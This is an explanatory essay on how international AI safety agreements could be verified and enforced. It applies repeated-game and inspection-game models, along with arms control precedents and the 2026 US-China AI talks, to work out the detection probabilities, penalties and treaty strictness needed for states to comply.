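# Verification and enforcement design in international AI safety agreements

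## What an AI safety agreement asks of its parties

In an international AI safety agreement, states accept common limits on how they and the companies under their jurisdiction develop the most capable AI systems. The agreement can be a treaty with its own inspectors, a framework whose details the parties settle later, or a joint statement by two heads of government. Its core is a minimum safety standard, which sets the least a party must do or the most it may do. A party is in compliance if it meets the standard in a given period. It commits a violation if it falls short of the standard or does something the agreement forbids, whether openly or in secret.

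Most proposals base the standard on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals published from 2023 on, gives two reasons. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and so potentially more dangerous. Compute is also a physical resource with a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can count it and, if necessary, withhold it. But the link between compute and capability is only an observed regularity, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so the parties would have to revise any threshold regularly.

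In one form of agreement, declaration and monitoring, each party reports every training run above a compute threshold and accepts checks on it. The thresholds in the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues collected range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Their own proposal also takes this form. Above the threshold, developers would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance practices, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

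The other form is a mutual pause, in which the parties stop all training above a ceiling, either for a fixed time or until some condition holds. Several proposals include such a pause as their top tier. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would ban development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP outright, while Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors would prohibit work above a level of "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

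A declaration regime requires parties to disclose information but lets them keep their models. A party violates it by failing to declare a training run or by breaking the conditions of a declared one, so inspectors have to compare what happens in a data centre with what the party reported. Under a pause, the parties give up the models themselves. Violations are easier to prove, since any run above the ceiling is one, but a party that cheats also stands to gain more because its competitors have paused.

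Either form needs both verification and enforcement. Verification means the methods by which one party checks whether another complies, and enforcement means penalizing violations, for example through sanctions or the loss of chip supplies. A state that discovers a rival's secret training run needs some way to respond, and even heavy sanctions are useless if nobody can find the run that would trigger them. The wording of the standard affects how easily compliance can be verified. A duty to build only safe models would be very hard to verify because, as the UK's AI Security Institute has said of its own work, present tests cannot certify that a system is safe. A cap on compute would be easier to verify because it gives inspectors a quantity to measure.

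States sign AI safety agreements, but companies do most of the training, so compliance depends on both. A government can violate an agreement deliberately, by running a secret project or helping a company hide one, or unintentionally, because it does not know what its companies are doing. Even a very modest arrangement faces this problem, such as the plan for the United States and China to warn each other of AI accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when an incident is grave enough to pass on.

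### Why compliance is in doubt

No authority above states can make them keep their agreements, and a lead in AI promises commercial and military advantage. A party may therefore sign and continue its own AI development while the others slow down, or fear that the others will do the same. Talks between the United States and China suggest how strong this suspicion can be. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that an American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side treated the subject as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, the US national security advisor at the time of the talks, later said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

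A simple game makes the problem exact. Two parties each decide, in a given period, whether to comply or to violate, and four payoffs describe how well a party does:

- C, when both comply
- T, when it alone violates (the temptation)
- R, when both violate and so race
- S, when it alone complies (the sucker's payoff)

From here on, we use the payoffs C = 3, T = 5, R = 1 and S = 0. We chose them for illustration, and they are not estimates for real states. Each cell below lists party A's payoff first, then party B's.

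| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A violates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by violating whether B complies (5 against 3) or violates (1 against 0). The same holds for B, so both violate and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here because T is greater than C.

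Now suppose that T is 2 instead of 5, so a lone violator does worse than it would if both parties complied. Neither party then wants to cheat on a partner that complies, but neither wants to be the only one complying, since 0 is less than 1. This is a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game or stag hunt, and what a party does depends on what it expects of the other. If A thinks that B will comply with probability q, compliance brings A an average of 3q, and violation brings 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Compliance is therefore the better choice when q is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, where T is 5, violation brings an average of 4q + 1, which is more than 3q for every value of q.

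The design of an agreement depends heavily on whether its parties face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, verification is enough, because each party will want to keep complying if it can see that the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, a party could still gain by violating the agreement, so something must also make violation leave it worse off.

### Is a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

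In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against the case for an American crash programme, modelled on the wartime atomic bomb project, to build artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, know what is at stake and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept these premises for the sake of argument and examine what else follows from them.

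The first danger of a race is war. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the leading project's data centres and chip plants before the project is finished. The leader escapes this danger only if its rivals do not understand the stakes, which contradicts the premise; if it can keep so large a project secret, which is unlikely; or if its rivals think they can win themselves, in which case its victory is far from assured. The second danger is loss of control. A system able to overpower a great power's military would also threaten the state that built it, and a leap in capability sudden enough to give a decisive lead is also the kind that is hardest to control. The third danger is that even a controlled superintelligence would give the few who command it so much power that democratic checks at home might not survive. A state has to avoid all three dangers to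 win. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they believe that others will. If so, a reliable verification regime would be enough to avoid the race.

A serious reply starts from the same premise of a decisive advantage. A breakout is a violation meant to win a lasting lead before the other parties can respond. If it succeeds, no one is left who could punish it, and the violator gains as much as one state can gain over others. A lone violator also faces less of some of the dangers, because without a competitor close behind, it can take more time to ensure that it can control its AI. Its risk of being attacked depends on whether anyone notices the project, so the argument from that risk already assumes that detection works.

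The disagreement depends on how likely disaster is and how much a successful violator gains. Suppose the 5 in the game is the payoff to a lone violator whose project succeeds, and a project ending in war or loss of control brings −20. If the chance of such an ending is d, the violator can expect 5(1 − d) − 20d, or 5 − 25d, which falls below the 3 from mutual compliance once d passes 8 per cent. If the prize is 50 instead of 5, representing a decisive lead, violation stays attractive until d passes about 67 per cent. These extra figures are invented, like the others. The Manhattan Trap argument therefore holds for leaders who think disaster likely, or who weigh it as heavily as the end of their state, but not for leaders who are confident of controlling what they build. An agreement's designers cannot directly observe which kind of leader they are dealing with.

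The argument is also limited to a race to superintelligence, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from the wish to keep a general technological advantage. They describe the latter as the dominant view in US politics. An agreement that caps ordinary frontier training would also bind states seeking that general advantage. For them, cheating carries smaller catastrophic risks but still offers commercial and military gains. It seems prudent to design for this harder case, so T stays above C in the running numbers.

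### Playing more than once

Rational parties do badly in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, but states deal with each other repeatedly, so a party that violates an agreement now can lose the other's cooperation later. In the running example, a violator gets 5 instead of 3 in the period of the violation. If the other party finds out and the agreement collapses, the violator gets 1 instead of 3 in every later period. Repetition can therefore make compliance worthwhile without a court or police, provided that violations are detected often enough. The next section covers how often that is.

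How much a party cares about later periods also matters. The discount factor δ (delta), which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight a party gives to the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next period counts as 2.7 today, and the same payoff one period later counts as 2.43. A payoff of 3 in every period, starting today, is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 today, compared with only 6 if δ = 0.5.

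Impatience lowers δ, as when a government looks no further than the next election, and so does doubt about whether there will be a next period. A state that expects a breakout to settle the contest within two years has little reason to protect a relationship it does not expect to last. This is another way a decisive lead undermines an agreement.

### The state of play in December 2026

As of December 2026, no international agreement on AI appears to require verification of what its parties train. In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues listed instruments ranging from the OECD's AI Principles of 2019 to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, and noted that many such efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

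The most important talks are between the United States and China. In November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to Sullivan, the Trump administration had little interest in going further until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. A first formal dialogue on AI followed in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that after President Xi's state visit to Washington the same month, both sides announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American announcement gave no date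 for opening the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement also didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

In November, the United States and China made more announcements but published little text. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements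 from the meeting include that understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi, but did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

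The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網), so far the only source for that date. News coverage up to early December does not seem to confirm that the round took place or to report any result. The two presidents are to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

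These steps do not change the payoffs of the game. An incident channel sets no minimum safety standard, so no party could prove that another had violated it. The Shenzhen understanding contains something like a standard, but it has no definitions, verification or penalty. The competition also continues, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows, though he sees the dialogue as useful for building confidence. Building confidence could help a good deal if the parties are in a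 trust dilemma, where each needs only a better opinion of the other's intentions, but it would change little in a prisoner's dilemma.

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-governmental group that organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published the most direct recent attempt to supply the missing verification, a paper by twelve researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries and proposes to begin by turning broad governance goals into concrete claims that another party can check. For instance, another party could check the claim that "no training run at this site exceeded the threshold", but not a promise to develop AI responsibly. The paper then discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches, and considers how the two countries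 could develop the tools through research that both trust. It proposes preparatory work and does not include a draft treaty. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both sides will take further research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

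## How likely detection must be for compliance to pay

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection and leaves open what response would deter violations. The repeated game helps answer that question by showing how likely detection must be to deter violations, given what a party would gain from cheating and lose if caught.

Suppose B complies and A is considering cheating. The detection probability p is the chance that B, or an inspectorate working for both, finds a violation in the period when it happens and attributes it to A. If A cheats, it earns T in every period until it is caught. It then incurs the penalty F, and from the next period on, the agreement ends and both sides race permanently.

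After a period in which nobody noticed anything, the violator is back where it started and faces the same choice again. If violating for one period does not pay, then violating for longer does not pay either. It is therefore enough to compare one period of violation with steady compliance:

- By violating, A gains T − C at once. In the running example this is 5 − 3 = 2.
- With probability p, A pays F and then gets R instead of C in every later period. The loss of C − R starts in the next period, so today it is worth (C − R)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals δ(C − R)/(1 − δ).

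Compliance pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

p × [F + δ(C − R)/(1 − δ)] ≥ T − C

With C = 3, R = 1 and δ = 0.8, the loss from the collapse of the agreement is 0.8 × 2/0.2 = 8. The compliance condition becomes p × (F + 8) ≥ 2, where p is the probability of detection and F is any further penalty. If there is no further penalty, p must be at least 2/8, or 25 per cent. A penalty of 2 lowers this minimum to 20 per cent, and a penalty of 12 lowers it to 10 per cent.

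The total payoffs confirm the result. Steady compliance is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. With no penalty and p at 25 per cent, a party that violates until someone catches it also expects 15. Its expected payoff rises to about 19 if p is 10 per cent and falls to about 13 if p is 40 per cent.

### Patience, penalties and repeated chances

The discount factor strongly affects these thresholds. The table shows the lowest detection probability at which compliance is the better choice, with the other payoffs unchanged.

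| | F = 0 | F = 2 | F = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ = 0.9** | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| **δ = 0.8** | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| **δ = 0.5** | 100% | 50% | 14% |
| **δ = 0.3** | impossible | 70% | 16% |

Patient parties comply even when detection is unlikely, because losing future cooperation is already a heavy punishment. A penalty of 12 makes little difference to the detection probability required for a party with δ = 0.9, but for a party with δ = 0.5 it cuts that probability from certainty to about one in seven. Formal penalties therefore matter most when the parties are impatient. Governments could rely mainly on the threat of the agreement's collapse if they value a long relationship, but not if they expect the contest to be over soon.

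If detection is certain and there is no penalty, the condition becomes a minimum level of patience, δ = 0.5 in this example. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, derive the same kind of threshold for contracts between parties that deal with each other indefinitely.

In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), δ reflects only uncertainty about whether there will be a next round. The game has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so δ is 0.8. δ can also reflect impatience. If a government gives next year's payoff a weight of 0.9 and sees a one-in-nine chance that the agreement will end anyway, its δ is 0.9 × 8/9, which is also 0.8. A change of government or a military crisis that made the agreement seem more likely to end would raise the detection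 probability it needs, even if the inspectors and technology stayed the same.

If inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of detecting a violation in each period, their total chance of detecting it rises the longer it continues. The chance of escaping detection for four periods is 0.75⁴, or 32 per cent, so inspectors have a 68 per cent chance of finding the violation within four periods and a 90 per cent chance within eight. A secret programme that needs several years to produce anything useful is therefore much more likely to be detected than a single forbidden training run.

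This calculation assumes that the chance of detection in each period is independent of earlier results, which is not always realistic. If inspectors miss a hidden data centre because they have no source of information about that region, they will probably miss it the next year for the same reason. The total chance of detection then grows more slowly than calculated. New kinds of evidence, such as a defector's testimony or a change in electricity use, would raise it more than repeating the same checks.

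### Trading detection against punishment

The compliance condition is related to an older idea in the economics of crime. In 1968 Gary Becker argued that offenders weigh their gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. A state can therefore deter crime equally well if it detects offenders less often but punishes them more harshly. Since detection takes staff and equipment while a fine costs little to impose, the cheapest policy seems to be very large fines with very little policing.

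In the running example, with δ = 0.8, a penalty of 32 would lower the required detection probability to 5 per cent, and a penalty of 192 would lower it to 1 per cent. States cannot credibly threaten each other with unlimited losses, so there is a limit to how far an agreement can lower the required probability by raising the penalty.

The repeated game also differs from Becker's simplest case, in which an offender loses only the fine, so doubling the fine deters a risk-neutral offender as much as doubling the chance of detection. Under an agreement, detection also triggers the collapse of cooperation, so p multiplies the whole loss, while F is only one part of it. If F = 2 and p = 20 per cent, the expected loss just equals the gain of 2. Doubling p raises the expected loss to 4, but doubling F raises it only to 2.4. Better detection therefore deters more than a larger fine as long as the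 parties value their future cooperation, and the difference grows the more they value it.

### What the detection probability measures

The p in the condition is the probability that the whole verification regime detects a violation. A regime usually has several tasks, such as finding undeclared data centres and checking what happens inside declared ones. A rational violator will choose the route on which inspectors are least likely to catch it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore puts a regime's chance of detecting a violation at roughly that of its weakest part.

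Suppose a regime has an 80 per cent chance of finding an undeclared data centre, but only a 15 per cent chance of noticing a falsely reported training run at a declared one. For a party able to use either route, p is about 15 per cent, below the 25 per cent needed in the running example. Spending more on the search for secret sites would not raise p. Using the lowest probability as p is an approximation, because the route least likely to be detected may be too expensive for the violator, and a party might also spread many small violations over several routes.

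Even on a single route, p depends on both how often inspectors look and how reliably they find what they are looking for. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), for example, proposes satellites that would search for nuclear weapons in orbit by firing a particle beam at other satellites and measuring the radiation that comes back. Each inspection should have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a weapon. If inspectors checked four satellites in ten at random, a violator with one weapon would have a 36 per cent chance of being caught. According to the paper, random sampling that gives a violator a 37 per cent chance of discovery may be quite enough to deter, and many regimes rely on this kind of deterrence, including the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear material.

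The threshold depends on what a violator stands to gain and lose, so neither 25 nor 37 per cent is a general standard. A regime that cannot check everything may still be able to deter violations by checking at random.

### The inspector is a player too

So far we have treated p as fixed, but it depends on how often inspectors choose to inspect, and they have reasons to limit inspections. Inspections cost money, occupy scarce experts and irritate the host. If everyone seems to be complying, the inspectorate or the government that funds it may be tempted to cut back.

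*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces inspection games to work by Dresher and Kuhn in the 1960s on monitoring arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the simplest version, which lasts one period, an inspector decides whether to inspect and a party decides whether to violate, each without knowing the other's choice. If the party violates, it gains g when the inspector does not inspect and loses F when the inspector does. The inspector loses k by inspecting, but an inspection always finds a violation in time to prevent harm. If the inspector misses a violation, it loses H, which is larger than k. Each cell lists the inspector's payoff first.

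| | Party complies | Party violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −k, 0 | −k, −F |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −H, g |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always came, the party would comply. The inspector would then stay away to save the cost of inspecting, so the party would violate, which would bring the inspector back. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

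If the inspector inspects with probability x, a violator's expected payoff is (1 − x)g − xF. This equals the payoff from compliance, 0, when x = g/(g + F). If the party violates with probability y, the inspector expects to lose yH by not inspecting and k by inspecting. These losses are equal when y = k/H.

The penalty F appears in the formula for inspections but not in the formula for violations. For illustration only, let g = 2, the same as T − C in the running example, and let k = 1 and H = 20, so k/H is 5 per cent.

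| | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **F = 2** | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| **F = 6** | 25% | 5% | 3.75% |

Tripling the penalty halves the number of inspections but does not change the number of violations, so the inspector misses more of them. Its expected loss is 1 in both cases, because the extra harm from missed violations cancels out the benefit of fewer inspections.

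Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that deterrence theorists in Becker's tradition wrongly treat the chance of detection as fixed. His example was a driver in a hurry who does not know whether the police are nearby. If the chance of meeting them were fixed, higher fines would reduce speeding. Tsebelis argued that the police, unlike the weather, respond to what people do, and will relax once drivers slow down. He called the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone until he found a footprint. He applied the same reasoning to regulated firms and to economic sanctions between states.

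According to Tsebelis, the result holds even if the players are not perfectly rational. Drivers and police would settle at the same rates, he argued, if they switched to whatever had worked better lately, or if they were slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. Others disputed the argument for several years. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that his main criticism of decision theory had survived the commentaries. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, obtained the same result from two more models, while acknowledging that other models of police and public lead to different conclusions.

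His empirical support in 1989 was indirect. He cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence insufficient to confirm that penalties deter crime. Penalties may have no effect, or they may have one that the studies of the time could not measure.

Even so, the model implies that if inspectors are free to decide when to inspect, the way to reduce violations of an AI agreement is to change the inspectors' own incentives. Halving the cost of inspections would halve the violation rate in the example, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and so would doubling the inspector's loss from a missed violation. An inspectorate that answers to the states that a secret training run would endanger has more reason to search thoroughly than one whose staff suffer little if they miss it.

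### Committing to an inspection rate

Tsebelis's result assumes that the inspector can adjust its inspection rate. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that the outcome changes if the inspector can announce a rate in advance and commit to it. Game theorists call this inspector leadership because the inspector moves first and the inspected party responds.

Suppose g = 2, F = 2 and the inspector commits to inspecting with a probability of 51 per cent. A violator can then expect 0.49 × 2 − 0.51 × 2 = −0.04, which is slightly worse than complying, so a rational party always complies. Violations fall from 5 per cent to zero. The inspector's expected cost falls from 1 to 0.51 because there is no longer any harm from missed violations. If the penalty is 6, an inspection rate of 26 per cent is enough and the expected cost falls to 0.26. A larger penalty now lowers the inspector's expected cost without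 encouraging violations, so Becker's trade-off holds again.

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves the result for a general game of this type. If the inspector commits to the same inspection rate as in the simultaneous game, the party complies instead of mixing compliance with violation. The party is indifferent at exactly that rate, but the inspector could make it prefer compliance with a tiny increase.

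Tsebelis had considered games in which one side moves first, and thought his result still held. He argued that police who patrolled more often than the equilibrium rate would stop all speeding and would then want to patrol less. This is true of police who can change how often they patrol, but commitment removes that option. Von Stengel points out that the inspector needs this power to commit because it would otherwise have no reason to keep inspecting a party that complies.

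*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows that it is natural for the inspector to move first by announcing its strategy. Von Stengel's reason is that a party that has promised to obey the rules cannot openly announce that it will break them, whereas an inspector loses nothing by announcing how often it will check. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) assumes that inspectors notify the inspected party of their safeguards procedures in advance, and finds that under reasonable assumptions the party then complies. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a book on data verification, notes that inspected parties choose legal behaviour in the vast majority of cases. This is to be expected if commitment works, but a simultaneous game with inexpensive inspections would also produce few violations.

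For an AI agreement, commitment would mean fixing the inspection rate in the treaty. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections together with a public randomisation device. For instance, a monthly draw that all parties can check might select a quarter of the declared data centres. The parties would know the rate, but no operator would know in advance when it would be inspected. The treaty would also have to guarantee access to the selected sites, since a host that can refuse or delay a visit can lower p whenever it has something to hide.

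The harder problem is keeping the inspection rate up when nothing seems wrong. Inspections may be preventing violations, but after several years without one, legislators will ask why they are paying for inspections that find nothing, and diplomats may offer to skip a few before a summit. Multi-year funding would protect the rate, as would a rule barring inspectors and governments from waiving visits. Publishing the number of completed inspections would let every party check that the inspectorate is doing as many as it promised.

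A fixed number of inspections is a weaker commitment than a fixed frequency, because the party can count the visits. In Dresher's game, an inspector must spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. Suppose there is one inspection for four quarters, and the party wants to violate once, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 1 if caught. Under von Stengel's formulas, the inspector's best plan gives each of the first three quarters a 20 per cent chance of inspection and the last a 40 per cent chance.

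Even if the inspector commits to this plan, the party can comply until the visit is over and then violate safely, unless the visit comes in the last quarter. The party therefore gets away with a violation 60 per cent of the time. A chance of inspection just over 50 per cent in every quarter, regardless of earlier visits, would deter violations all year, but it would require about two inspections a year instead of one.

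### Where the condition breaks down

The compliance condition assumes that discovery ends cooperation permanently. States often resume cooperation after a dispute, and a party that expects this has less to lose from being caught. If both sides raced for four periods after each discovery and then returned to the agreement, the loss in the running example (with δ = 0.8 and F = 0) would fall from 8 to about 4.7, and the required detection probability would rise from 25 to about 42 per cent.

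A party's belief about p matters more than p itself. An overconfident government may cheat even though inspectors are very likely to catch it, so inspectors benefit from showing what they can do, as long as this does not teach violators how to hide. The condition also leaves out false alarms, which make compliance less attractive by exposing innocent parties to punishment.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee compliance. As in a trust dilemma, a party that expects the other to race will usually race too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds the same in a model of a pause in AI development, where enough monitoring makes mutual compliance possible but a race can still occur.

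The most important assumption is that each period starts from the same position, even after an undetected violation. In the running example, a violator that escapes detection earns 5 for one period. A secret project that won a decisive lead would permanently change the starting position for later periods.

Suppose that a violator who goes undetected for one period receives 5 in that period and in every later one. With δ = 0.8 and no penalty, a successful violator gets 25 in total, a violator caught in the first period gets 9, and a complying party gets 15. The probability of detection must now be at least 62.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent before. If success brings 50 in every later period, the threshold is about 97 per cent. Patience no longer helps in the same way, because a patient party also values the lasting gains from a successful violation.

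In Gan's model, a breakout succeeds if it stays hidden long enough that the other country can no longer respond. With his illustrative payoffs of 2.5 for cooperation, 3.2 for a successful breakout and 1 for a race, inspectors need only a 32 per cent chance of finding a breakout in time to deter it. He concludes that deterrence "does not require near-certain detection". The threshold is this low because a successful breakout adds only 0.7 to the payoff from cooperation, while being discovered leaves the violator 1.5 worse off than cooperating.

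At that threshold, however, a country that tried a breakout anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Deterrence protects other countries only if the potential violator makes the calculation described in the model. If a government did not want to rely on this and wanted to limit the chance of a successful breakout to 10 per cent, it would need a 90 per cent chance of timely detection. By Gan's formula, this takes about six times as much monitoring as deterrence does, and more than three times as much as either country in his example would pay for.

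## How strict the minimum safety standard can be

So far the payoffs have been fixed. In practice the parties also negotiate how strict the standard is, which changes both what they gain by complying and what one of them could gain by cheating. A ceiling just below the largest planned training run adds little safety, but the parties also have little reason to break it. A lower ceiling prevents more of the dangerous work but gives a secret violator a bigger lead over competitors that comply.

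Let z be the strictness of the standard. At z = 0 the agreement demands nothing, and at z = 1 the payoffs are those of the running example. Suppose that

- mutual compliance is better than a race by C − R = 4z − 2z²
- a lone violator gains T − C = 2z² on top of what mutual compliance would bring.

These formulas, like the payoffs before them, are invented for illustration. In the first, 4z is the added safety and 2z² is the loss from giving up useful AI. The gain from cooperation peaks at z = 1, and beyond that point the parties lose more from further tightening than they gain in safety. The temptation keeps growing as z increases. The gain from cooperation grows at a rate of 4 − 4z and the temptation at a rate of 4z, so the temptation grows faster once z passes 0.5.

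With δ = 0.8 and no penalty, the compliance condition from the previous section becomes p × 4 × (4z − 2z²) ≥ 2z², which simplifies to p ≥ z/(8 − 4z).

| Strictness z | Gain from cooperation (C − R) | Temptation (T − C) | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 1.50 | 0.50 | 8% |
| **0.75** | 1.88 | 1.13 | 15% |
| **1** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 25% |
| **1.5** | 1.50 | 4.50 | 75% |

Minimum safety standards of z = 0.5 and z = 1.5 are worth the same to parties that comply, but the stricter one requires a detection probability nine times as high. At z = 1.6, detection would have to be certain, and no stricter standard could hold without a penalty.

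If inspectors can detect only 15 per cent of violations, the strictest standard that holds is z = 0.75, although z = 1 would be best if everyone complied. The parties still gain 1.88 of a possible 2. If they insisted on z = 1, each would do better by cheating, and they could end up in a race and gain nothing. To hold z = 1 at this detection rate, they would need a penalty of about 5.3. With detection at 5 per cent and no penalty, the strictest workable standard falls to about 0.33 and the gain to 1.11.

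Arms control negotiators have fitted a standard to what they could detect. The 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit underground tests until 1974, and even then they capped their yield at 150 kilotons instead of banning them.

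### Why states keep most of their treaties

States appear to keep most of their agreements, usually without any threat of punishment, which may seem odd if strict standards are hard to sustain. Two schools of thought explain this compliance differently, and they give different advice on how strict an AI standard can be.

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to comply with their treaties. They doubt that anyone could measure this, since it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for its border with Turkey against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They expect compliance because governments save effort by following an established rule instead of constantly recalculating their interests, negotiate treaties that suit those interests, and have officials who feel bound by law. They also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of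 American foreign relations and identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and compliance was seriously in question.

Chayes and Chayes argue that most breaches of a treaty are unintentional. The wording may be ambiguous, a government may lack the capacity to do what it promised, or the social and economic changes the treaty requires may take longer than expected. They recommend clearer rules, technical help, more transparency and better ways to settle disputes. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

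Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, call this the managerial school. They accept that compliance is generally good but think it proves much less than the managerialists suppose. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have harmed the local orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States, too, choose which treaties to sign, and may avoid those they would be tempted to break.

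Downs and colleagues measure the depth of cooperation by how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states with tariffs of 100 per cent agree on equal cuts. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, as in the example with z. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of a permanent breakdown cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent.

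Their historical evidence fits the model fairly well. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly existing levels, and its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. According to one analysis they cite, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals mostly required cuts that polluters were already willing to make. When governments agreed to deeper trade liberalisation in the Uruguay Round, they also strengthened enforcement. Either party to a trade dispute could previously block retaliation, but the World Trade Organization now approves it automatically unless the members unanimously reject it.

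Two arms control treaties seem to count against the argument that deep agreements need enforcement. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and START cut warheads by about 40 per cent, both without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so its earlier plans are a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This is more convincing for START than for the missile treaty, which was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The measure of depth is uncertain because it depends on a guess about what states would otherwise have done.

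The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is harder for the managerial school to explain. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced. Vague wording cannot explain why ships exceeded a limit set in tons, and the navies could have built smaller ones. Scher and colleagues cite the same treaty as a precedent for an AI limit set below what developers already do. The treaty shows that great powers can agree to such a limit, but its compliance record is discouraging. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows a plan can be put into effect but does not show that it will work.

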